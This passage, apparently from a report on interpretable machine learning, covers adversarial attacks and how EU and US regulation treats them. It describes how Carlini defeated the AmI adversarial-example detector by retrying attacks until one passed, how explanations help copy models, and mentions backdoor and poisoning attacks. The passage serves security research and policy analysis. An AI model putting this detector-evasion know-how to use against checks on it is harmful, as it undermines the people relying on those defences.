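Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well. People often keep the black box instead and train a second model to explain it. Rudin objects that these explanations must sometimes be wrong, since a second model that always matched the black box could replace it. If the second model agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

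Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts used for bail and parole decisions. It requires more than 130 facts about each person. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced this alternative, in which the first matching line applies:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
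- If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar true and false positive rates. The list is also less prone to data-entry errors. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires contain an error. With 130 independent entries, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 3% for a form that asks only for age, sex and prior offences.

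Interpretable models are also easier to debug. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%, but interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen. Correcting these improved performance significantly. She also argues that readable models help people add outside knowledge. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge could see this if the model were public. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) also let an expert overwrite a concept that the model has predicted wrongly.

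These advantages matter for security, because an attacker can exploit an undetected error or shortcut. But Rudin's argument concerns unintended errors and accountability, and it is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features, where no neural component is needed. She extends it to images through ProtoPNet, which she helped design, and stresses that the similarities it displays are the ones it actually computes. If an attacker alters a photograph of a bird so that ProtoPNet misclassifies the species, the model still displays the similarities that led to its answer, even though the explanation is wrong about the bird.

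Rudin also discusses a neural network that recognised the word "portable" on x-rays, a word that reveals the type of equipment. She claims that an interpretable or even an explained model would have exposed the problem. Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment is a counterexample, because their prototype networks relied on JPEG artefacts while the explanations showed heads and wings as usual.

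### Concept rules as targets for testing

Named concepts let a tester write rules that the model should satisfy, such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", and search for images that break them. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, call this a concept-based property attack (ConPAtt). An ordinary network has no output for "octagonal", so they propose attaching a small linear classifier for each concept to one of its hidden layers, while keeping the network's own weights fixed. In a CBM, the tester could use the existing concept values instead.

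To search with gradients, the tester needs a numerical truth value for the rule. In one common form of fuzzy logic, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. Writing the rule as "not (red and octagonal), or stop sign" gives

max(1 − min(red, octagonal), stop sign).

| | Red | Octagonal | Stop sign | Truth of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
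| Original image | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Attack hides the class | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attack hides the class and the shape | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

PGD can lower this truth value just as it lowers a class score. A different rule, "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign", leads the search to images that the network still classifies correctly but in which it no longer detects the octagon. Ordinary attacks on the class don't target this failure, which resembles the result of the erasure attack of Sinha and colleagues.

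The last row of the table shows the weakness of such rules. A car would miss the stop sign, but the rule appears to hold because its conditions are no longer met. Dankworth and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they don't use rule compliance as their main measure of success.

Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the class outputs that break a rule of the form "if these concepts, then this class" are a subset of the outputs that would count as successes for an ordinary attack. They suggest that this smaller set could make attacks more useful for training, but the proof doesn't show this, because a stricter target can also be harder to reach.

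The 2026 paper tested the idea on handwritten digits, traffic signs and a biased version of the traffic signs, in which a small coloured rectangle revealed the class. The table shows F1 scores for the biased signs. "Rule training" means retraining on images that break the rules, and "PGD training" means ordinary adversarial training.

| Network | Unattacked, no retraining | Unattacked, PGD training | Unattacked, rule training | PGD images, PGD training | PGD images, rule training |
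|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.890 | 0.849 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.794 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.659 | 0.645 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.885 | 0.676 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.943 | 0.937 |

Rule training helped slightly more than ordinary adversarial training against the rectangles in three of the five networks, by 0.005 to 0.020. Ordinary adversarial training did better against PGD in all 15 combinations of network and dataset. As a control, Dankworth and colleagues trained on images altered to satisfy the rules more strongly. This matched or beat rule training against PGD in five of the 15 combinations, so much of the benefit may come from training on altered images of any kind.

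The scores on PGD images are probably too high. The attack budget was 0.3, which is 30% of the brightness range if pixels run from 0 to 1. An F1 score of 0.94 under an attack that large would be extraordinary for traffic signs. Dankworth and colleagues don't state in the main text whether they made new attack images for each retrained network. If they reused images made against the original network, the test shows little about robustness to an attacker who adapts. ConPAtt is therefore more convincing as a way to find inconsistent behaviour than as a defence.

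### What a human reviewer can check

A reviewer of a CBM sees the image and the values that the concept predictor g outputs, but not how g computed them. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which Raman and colleagues covered the part of an image that showed a concept, and the models still output high-confidence values for that concept. So a reviewer who sees "black wings" next to an image of a bird with black wings can't tell whether g used the wings to produce that value.

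Ordinary errors also make attacks harder to notice. A CBM can get a dozen or so concepts wrong on an unaltered bird photograph, so one more error caused by an attack would hardly stand out. A radiologist who checks ten findings on a knee x-ray has a better chance of noticing an attack, provided that g is usually right.

There is little direct evidence on how well people detect attacked explanations. In the backdoor study of Lai and colleagues, three specialists mostly failed to find the triggers, but the test was small and they weren't experts on birds. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that confirmation bias makes people accept plausible prototype matches, but they didn't test this on users.

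A useful study would give clinicians a mixture of attacked and unattacked cases without telling them how many were attacked. It would record missed attacks, false alarms and the final diagnoses. It should also include attacks that leave every thresholded concept correct.

### A defence built on interpretability

Face recognition offers a direct test of whether interpretability can expose attacks. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Attacks Meet Interpretability* that a network recognises a normal photograph by features such as the eyes and nose, whereas an adversarial example works through neurons with no clear meaning to people. Their detector, AmI, looks for a mismatch between the two. They built it for VGG-Face, a well-known face-recognition network, in four steps.

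1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and record the neurons that change most.
2. Paste the original nose onto other faces, and record the neurons that hardly change.
3. Keep the neurons that appear in both lists. Tao and colleagues call these the witnesses for "nose", and repeat the procedure for the other features.
4. Make a second version of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons.

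AmI rejects a photograph if the two versions of the network identify different people. Tao and colleagues reported that it detected 94% of adversarial examples across seven kinds of attack and wrongly rejected 9.91% of normal photographs. At these rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 100 of 10,000 photographs were attacks, AmI would catch 94 of them and reject about 981 normal photographs.

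A few months later, Nicholas Carlini published a reply titled *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019). Its abstract consists of the word "No". Carlini noted that the original paper had no threat model. Tao and colleagues told him privately that they had meant to limit the change to each pixel to 0.01, about a third of what almost all earlier work allowed.

His attack stayed within that budget and did not account for the defence when altering a photograph. He picked a wrong identity at random, altered the photograph until the original network gave that identity with high confidence, and then checked whether AmI's second network gave the same identity. If not, he tried another. The attack eventually succeeded on every photograph, with a median of 25 attempts, so AmI's detection rate was 0%, lower than its false positive rate.

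The two results are compatible. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a success rate of about 2.7%, so AmI would have rejected about 97% of individual attempts, close to the 94% that Tao and colleagues reported. But an attacker who has the code can make all the failed attempts in private and submit only the one that works, so a detection rate averaged over ready-made attacks doesn't measure security against that attacker.

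The detector measured whether two closely related networks agreed, not whether a decision rested on eyes and noses. An image can fool both networks in the same way.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (Ma, Ye and Mehnaz, 2023) later defended AmI in part. It found that AmI detected only 19% to 66% of six kinds of attack with its default settings, compared with the published 85% to 98%. Ma and colleagues could reproduce the published figures only by choosing a different value of one setting for most of the attacks, which a defender can't do because they don't know which attack will come. But they also found a value that caught all the examples that had evaded the default version in their rerun of Carlini's attack, and they criticised Carlini for counting only missed attacks.

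*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) reports that, with that value, AmI flagged 4,948 of 5,385 images (92%) that had not fooled the original network. These were failed attacks, so the rate for normal photographs could differ, but a detector that flags nearly everything will also flag successful attacks. Only three cases in this paper support the claim that AmI with this value catches what the default version missed. Detection also varied with the operating system and the software framework.

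### Openness and the copying of models

Explanations can help an outsider copy a model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2018) studies explanations that show the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query is enough to copy the model. In the earlier four-pixel example, that query would return 2, −3, 1 and −1. From predictions alone, an outsider needs 784 queries to copy a one-layer network for handwritten digits, one for each pixel.

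Milli and colleagues also give an algorithm for a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ·max(Aᵢ·x, 0),

where Aᵢ is the list of input weights of hidden unit i and wᵢ is its output weight. Each unit is active on one side of a boundary and inactive on the other. Between boundaries the gradient is constant, and crossing the boundary of unit i changes it by exactly wᵢAᵢ. The algorithm searches along a random line for each jump in the gradient, then works out the signs from further queries. If the hidden units' weight lists are linearly independent, a network with h hidden units takes on the order of h·log h queries, whatever the size of the image. Without gradients, the number must grow at least in proportion to h times the number of pixels.

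In experiments on handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 ordinary queries to do the same. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made almost no difference. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. A CBM that reports 112 concept values for each photograph might also be easier to copy, since every query returns much more than a species name, but Milli and colleagues didn't test this.

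Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies that used explanations to copy models or extract private data, 13 of them on copying. They stress that researchers should compare the same attack with and without explanations, because many studies also change other things. In one of the better-controlled comparisons, explanations made the copies more accurate by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and 9.25 points on small colour photographs.

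Switching off the explanations doesn't stop these attacks, because an attacker can derive substitute explanations from the model's predictions. Oksuz and colleagues found no defence that works against every attack. For example, limiting the number of queries doesn't help a patient if someone has stolen their explanation report.

A copy of a model lets an attacker avoid licence fees and also prepare attacks on the original. Ma and Ye describe how an attacker can train a substitute, compute adversarial examples on it with full access, and send them to the original model, where they are likely to work because attacks often transfer between models. Brown and Kvinge saw such transfer when they altered the example images that define a concept. The attacks on text classifiers that Sourati and colleagues tested didn't require a copy, only the model's outputs. Keeping the weights secret can make an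 attack slower or more expensive, but a security claim shouldn't depend on it.

Openness also helps defenders. Carlini built his attack on code that Tao and colleagues had released. Without that code, the 94% detection rate might have gone unchallenged for longer, but the delay would not have made a company relying on it any safer.

### Gaming a rule and deceiving a network

If people can read a rule, they can change their behaviour to suit it. Rudin doubts that this justifies secrecy. She thinks a system that people can game was probably badly designed, and that raising a credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. She also gives the example of a rejected borrower who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, and who could respond in several ways.

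| What the borrower does | What changes | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Repays $1,000 | The debt and the risk of default | Accept the application |
| Replaces $1,000 with a private loan that the form doesn't ask about | The recorded debt, but not the risk | Ask about all debts |
| Reports $1,000 less than the true debt | Only the form | Check the credit record |
| Alters a few pixels of a scanned statement so that a network misreads the amount | Only the network's reading | Test the network against attacks, or have a person read the statement |

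Rudin's reply works for the borrower who repays the debt, but the private loan is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people try to influence it. Rudin's solution is a better rule, but the designer may not have one, because many facts that predict an outcome don't cause it. Changing those facts makes the predicted outcome more favorable without improving the actual outcome.

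When an attacker can report false inputs, a readable rule helps both the attacker and the auditor. The CORELS list predicts arrest for a 40-year-old with four prior offences. Removing one offence from the record reverses the prediction, so an attacker knows which entry to falsify. An auditor knows to verify the same entry and can do so in the court's files.

The altered scan is a different problem, because the rule, the debt and the visible text all stay the same. The error occurs in the neural component, before the rule applies, so improving the rule doesn't help. Publishing or hiding the rule also makes little difference, because the attacker only needs to know enough about it to tell which reading would help.

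### Which security claims interpretability can support

Developers can use the readable part of a model to support claims about what happens once the concept values are set. They also need evidence about g to support claims about the image, and evidence about people to support claims about reviewers.

| Security claim | What the readable part contributes | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A given change in the concepts can't reverse the decision | For a linear head, an exact proof | None |
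| A false entry in a record can change a risk score by at most a known amount | The points table | Checks that the records are genuine |
| Only the named concepts affect the decision | A diagram that shows any bypass | Tests for leakage, or thresholded concepts whose number is small |
| No image change within the budget alters the decision | The margin that g's errors must exceed | A certificate for g and the head together |
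| The model withstands practical attacks | Named targets for the tests | Adaptive attacks on both the class and the concepts |
| The model contains no backdoor | Head weights that may look suspicious | Checks of the training data and of g |
| A reviewer will notice an attack | Findings to compare with the image | A study with attacked and unattacked cases |

An outside auditor can check the first two claims from the published weights or points alone, without access to g. To check the others, the auditor needs access to the neural component, the training data or the people who will use the system.

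## What medical and legal regulation says about adversarial inputs

Lawmakers and regulators now name adversarial examples and data poisoning as risks that developers of medical and legal AI systems should address. Interpretable models are not exempt. The relevant documents differ in legal force. Binding law, such as a statute or court ruling, creates duties. Guidance explains how an authority interprets the law, and developers may comply in other ways. Standards are voluntary, but in the European Union a system that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

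### Which systems the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, reserves its main technical requirements for high-risk systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, as the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products before sale. Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation places software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by a notified body. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) that grades knee x-rays for a radiologist would therefore be high-risk.

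For courts and police, the Act lists high-risk uses in its Annex III. They include systems that:

- help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case;
- help the police to evaluate the reliability of evidence;
- help the police to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, when the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling.

Article 5 bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

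The Act exempts purely ancillary work, such as anonymising judgments, communication between staff and administrative tasks (Recital 61). Article 6(3) also exempts Annex III systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk and don't profile people. The developer must still document why the exemption applies and register the system.

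These exemptions depend on a system's purpose, not on how easily someone could attack it. A tool that translates or indexes case files may count as preparatory, in which case the Act's requirement to resist attacks doesn't apply to it. If a party alters a scanned contract so that such a tool misreads a date, the judge may still start from a false summary.

Some interpretable models fall outside the Act. Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people. This exclusion probably covers the stroke score CHADS2, because a panel of experts chose its points. The CORELS rule list for predicting arrests probably counts as AI under the Act, because an algorithm learned it from data.

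### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of all three throughout a system's life. Paragraph 4 deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 deals with unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

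- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pretrained components;
- adversarial examples, or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake";
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

The Act thus places adversarial robustness under cybersecurity, whereas machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for both deliberate attacks and accidental changes. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. analyse Article 15 in light of that research and find shortcomings in its provisions. They want their analysis to inform the standards and benchmarks that will make the article's requirements measurable. They discuss non-adversarial robustness mainly in terms of changes in the data distribution, such as the JPEG compression that misled Hoffmann and colleagues' prototype networks. A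 developer who tests only for such changes has no evidence of robustness to the attacks covered by Article 15(5).

If the clinician sees the model's concepts, paragraph 5 probably covers an attack that changes the reported concepts but leaves the decision correct, as in Sinha and colleagues' example of a false bone spur. The concepts are then outputs of the system, and a false one is a mistake. A developer could argue that they are internal values, but would then find it hard to present them as the explanation.

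Another question is who counts as an unauthorised third party. An outsider who alters a scan clearly does. A supplier who sells a hospital a model with a backdoor is the provider, not a third party. However, the duty to deal with model poisoning covers a provider who unknowingly builds on a poisoned network. This duty is relevant to many CBMs and prototype networks because they start from networks trained by someone else.

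Someone who changes a rule list's output by deleting a prior offence from a file exploits a weakness in the record-keeping, but not obviously one in the AI system. Article 15 would therefore be a weak basis for requiring checks on the file. Other law, such as the criminal law on forgery, is more directly relevant.

### Transparency, oversight and explanation are separate duties

The Act deals with readability in other articles, and complying with them doesn't satisfy Article 15.

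| Article | Who owes the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider, to the organisation using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it properly |
| 14 | The provider, through the design | People can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it |
| 15 | The provider | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 86 | The organisation using the system, to the person affected | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

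Recital 66 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces beside Article 15, lists transparency, human oversight, and robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity as separate requirements. The Commission's request for standards also separates them. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* lists transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as four items.

A CBM with a linear head may meet much of what Articles 13 and 14 require, because users can read the concepts and overwrite them. The model helps with Article 15 only if the concept predictor g also withstands attack.

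The duties overlap in Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. These instructions would be incomplete if the provider reported accuracy on unaltered x-rays but no result under attack.

Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III. A defendant could use it to demand an explanation of a decision that relied on a reoffending score, but a patient generally could not use it after a medical device misread their x-ray, unless that use is also listed in Annex III.

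### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Article 15 doesn't yet apply to any high-risk system. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed it because the standards and the national authorities were late. This amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

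| Requirements apply from | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in Annex III | A reoffending score for a court |
| 2 August 2028 | Products under EU safety law, and their safety components | A CBM that grades knee x-rays |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the earlier date applies to AI in law enforcement and the administration of justice, and the later one applies to AI in medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

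The Omnibus postpones the high-risk classification along with Articles 13, 14 and 15. It doesn't mention the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in another chapter. But that right applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect before December 2027 either.

A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A court that starts using a reoffending score in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before the score has to meet Article 15.

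This rule could discourage providers from improving old systems. Adversarial training changes the weights of g, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether that is a significant change in design. If it is, a provider that makes an old system harder to attack takes on every requirement at once, which it could have avoided by leaving the system alone.

### Medical devices under two regulations

The Medical Device Regulation, (EU) 2017/745, already applies. Its Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, information security, verification and validation. Manufacturers must also specify the security measures the software needs, including protection against unauthorised access. The regulation doesn't name adversarial examples or poisoned training data, so a manufacturer could secure the hospital network and the login page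 without testing g against either.

The AI Act adds those attacks to what the manufacturer has to consider. *MDCG 2025-6*, joint guidance that the Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board issued in June 2025, explains how the two regulations fit together. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, points to Question 27 of the guidance, which confirms a single assessment in which the notified body examines the Article 15 evidence together with the rest of the device file. The guidance isn't binding, and its dates are outdated because it predates the Omnibus.

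The Omnibus negotiators considered moving medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's technical requirements don't apply directly to products in Section B, and the Commission has to write similar ones into the product rules. Parliament and the Council moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. Team-NB expects this to make little difference for developers, since the requirements would have reappeared in the device rules if devices had been moved.

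A Commission proposal from December 2025, COM(2025) 1023, would make the device rules the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The Commission would then have to add AI requirements to those rules, modeled on the AI Act's high-risk chapter, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. Manufacturers would still face similar duties, but the wording on adversarial examples could change.

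The Omnibus also contains a narrower route to the same result. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law gives at least as much protection as Articles 9 to 15, so that the Act's requirement can be limited there. The limitation must not reduce the overall level of protection. Such a limitation seems hard to justify for adversarial examples while the device rules don't mention them.

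Notified bodies for medical devices have until late January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, and Team-NB warns that they may need a completely new designation. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI that a body is competent to assess, including one for symbolic and expert systems and another for machine learning on images and video. A neural probabilistic circuit that reads scans seems to need both, because an assessor who understands only the rules could approve the readable part of the model without being able to judge the neural part, g.

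AI systems used in courts get less outside scrutiny. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require a conformity assessment by an outside body. The provider of a reoffending score therefore assesses its own compliance with Article 15.

### The European standards are unfinished

Article 15 doesn't specify how to test a system, so much depends in practice on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the parts of the Act it covers.

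| Subject | Document | State |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | prEN 18282 | Draft of May 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Project began in August 2026 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project began in August 2026 |

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal, gives the status of the first two. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* describes it as a set of management system requirements for any sector, so a certificate for it would not show that anyone had attacked the model.

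CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* is the most important document for adversarial inputs. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling adversarial attacks. Its testing chapter covers the choice of relevant attacks, test design, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. A provider would have to state a threat model to meet these requirements together.

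The draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal. But its principles state that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, that the document doesn't guarantee protection against every attack, and that a provider may replace a technique it can't reasonably apply if it justifies the alternative. This suggests that each provider will justify criteria for its own system rather than meet one threshold shared by all. The flexibility is sensible, since a limit on input changes that suits x-rays has no meaning for court records, but it also lets a provider choose an easy test unless the assessor objects.

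The public could comment on the draft until 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards institute. The planned publication date is 12 January 2027, and the draft can still change before then.

Work on robustness in the sense of paragraph 4 is further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* first listed a joint part on accuracy and robustness, with a start date of May 2025. The institute now lists the two as separate projects, both started on 4 August 2026, just under 16 months before the first court systems have to comply. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced faster procedures as an exceptional and temporary measure, but they can't make up for such a late start. The legal dates stay fixed even if the standards are not ready, in which case providers will have to show compliance without them.

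Providers of court software may have another way to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Under the Omnibus, a system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as complying with those requirements, but only to the extent that the provider's declaration of conformity covers them. A declaration that covers only passwords and updates would not show whether g resists adversarial examples. Medical devices can't use this option because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.

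### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is binding law. It applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks. The manufacturer must submit:

- a plan to monitor and fix vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them;
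- evidence of design and maintenance processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, including updates and patches;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

The section was not written for machine learning and doesn't mention trained weights, so a manufacturer might list the software library that runs g without disclosing where g's pretrained weights came from. A reviewer would need to know their origin to look for a poisoned network.

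The FDA finalised its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* in 2023 and revised it in June 2025 to cover section 524B. The agency asks manufacturers for a threat model, a security risk assessment, architecture diagrams and test results, including those from penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the system. It tells them to judge security risks by how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents don't give a reliable probability.

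This principle suits adversarial examples well. The altered x-ray in Sinha and colleagues' study would almost never arise by chance, so a conventional risk analysis might rate the risk as negligible, even though an attacker can produce the image on purpose.

In January 2025 the FDA published the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It lists data poisoning, model evasion, model stealing and data leakage among the threats, and recommends that manufacturers explain their controls. Its recommendations on transparency to users are separate. Even a final version would not be binding, so manufacturers could use other methods to meet the law.

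The draft gives penetration testing and fuzz testing as examples of security tests. Fuzz testing feeds a program malformed data to see whether it fails. It would rarely find an adversarial x-ray, because such an x-ray is a well-formed image and random changes seldom point in the direction that misleads the network. A manufacturer could follow these examples and still know little about its model's adversarial accuracy unless the penetration testers also ran gradient-based attacks on g.

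### Machine evidence in United States courts

American law has no counterpart to Article 15 for the courts. The nearest general requirement is Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert witnesses. The party that calls an expert must show that the testimony, more likely than not, will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

A party might avoid this test by submitting a model's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee published it for comment in August 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. It can't take effect before 1 December 2027, even if the judiciary and the Supreme Court approve it and Congress doesn't block it.

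Neither rule mentions deliberate manipulation of a model's input. A lawyer could raise it under the requirements for sufficient facts and reliable application, but a judge may look first at the method's known error rate, which is normally measured on unaltered inputs. If a face-matching system errs on 1% of ordinary photographs, that figure does not measure how often it errs on photographs that someone has altered to match a suspect.

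The committee drafted a separate addition to Rule 901, on authenticity, for items that generative AI may have fabricated, but held it back instead of publishing it with Rule 707. That draft would fit adversarial examples badly, since an attacker can make one by altering a genuine photograph without generative AI. The opposing party would also have to notice the change before it could challenge the photograph.

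*State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, concerned COMPAS, the score that Rudin criticises. Eric Loomis argued that a sentencing judge had violated his right to due process by considering the score, because the company that produced it kept its method secret. The court rejected the argument, partly because Loomis could check the score's inputs, which were his questionnaire answers and his criminal record.

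The court did bar judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from making it the determining factor in a sentence. Reports that contain a score must include warnings that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that studies had raised questions about how it classifies minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

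The decision binds only Wisconsin's courts, and it concerns accuracy and disclosure, not attacks. Its reasoning also depends on the defendant being able to read the inputs. Loomis could dispute a wrong answer on a form, but a defendant could not check every pixel of an image. If a court system used a neural component to read scanned files, checking the documents by eye would no longer show that the score was based on correct facts.

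### NIST's taxonomy and the ISO/IEC series

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary and applies to any sector. NIST published the current version in March 2025. The report classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and it reviews defences and their limits. Its main use is to give developers, buyers and regulators shared names for attacks.

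| Attack | Term in Article 15 | Nearest NIST category |
|---|---|---|
| Changing pixels to change the species | Adversarial example | Evasion |
| Changing pixels to change the concepts but not the class | Adversarial example, if the concepts are outputs | Evasion, but the fit is poor |
| Altering concept labels to plant a trigger (CAT) | Data poisoning | Backdoor poisoning |
| Publishing a network with a hidden backdoor | Model poisoning | Model poisoning |
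| Copying a model through its explanations | Confidentiality attack | Model extraction |

The second row is a gap for interpretable models. Accounts of evasion usually assume that the attacker wants a different prediction, so a tester working through the NIST categories may attack only the final class and never test whether an attacker can falsify the explanation.

Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series gives an overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 covers formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, as the interval calculations of Manginas and colleagues do. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage such methods. ISO and IEC publish their guidance on explainability separately, as TS 6254, which Portail Qualité lists beside the robustness series.

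CEN and CENELEC opened a project to adopt Part 2 as a European standard without changes. Adoption alone would not make it a test for Article 15, because the standard describes how to prove robustness but sets no minimum level. A provider could follow it correctly and certify the driving system of Manginas and colleagues only against perturbations smaller than one brightness level.

### No law sets a number

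None of the laws and guidance described above sets a minimum adversarial accuracy or a perturbation budget.

| Document | Legal force in October 2026 | Deliberate manipulation of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Named |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding law | Only through general IT security |
| *MDCG 2025-6* | Guidance | Through Article 15 |
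| prEN 18282 | Draft of a voluntary standard | Named, with a clause on testing |
| Section 524B | Binding law | Only through general cybersecurity |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Guidance | Through threat models and security tests |
| FDA text on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | Issued as draft guidance | Named |
| Federal Rule of Evidence 702 | Binding law | Not named |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Proposal, not in force | Not named |
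| *State v. Loomis* | Binding in Wisconsin | Not considered |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Voluntary | Classified in detail |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary | Methods for assessing robustness |

Lawmakers have good reasons to leave numerical robustness requirements out of a law. Any figure would have to refer to a particular attack, and a stronger attack published the following year could make it worthless. Lawmakers would also have to choose one perturbation budget for x-rays, contracts and voice recordings.

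The drawback is that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, so someone has to decide what level of robustness it requires. The manufacturer of a medical device in Europe proposes a level, which a notified body can reject. The provider of a reoffending score both proposes the level and decides whether the system meets it, and an authority may examine that choice only after a court has started using the score.

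## Setting a robustness requirement for a medical and a legal system

Laws that name adversarial examples require an appropriate level of protection but set no number. Someone therefore has to turn the duty into a test that a model can pass or fail, which takes six decisions:

1. Who gains from an error, and from which error?
2. Where can that person alter the input?
3. Which alterations leave the input's true meaning intact, so that the right answer stays the same?
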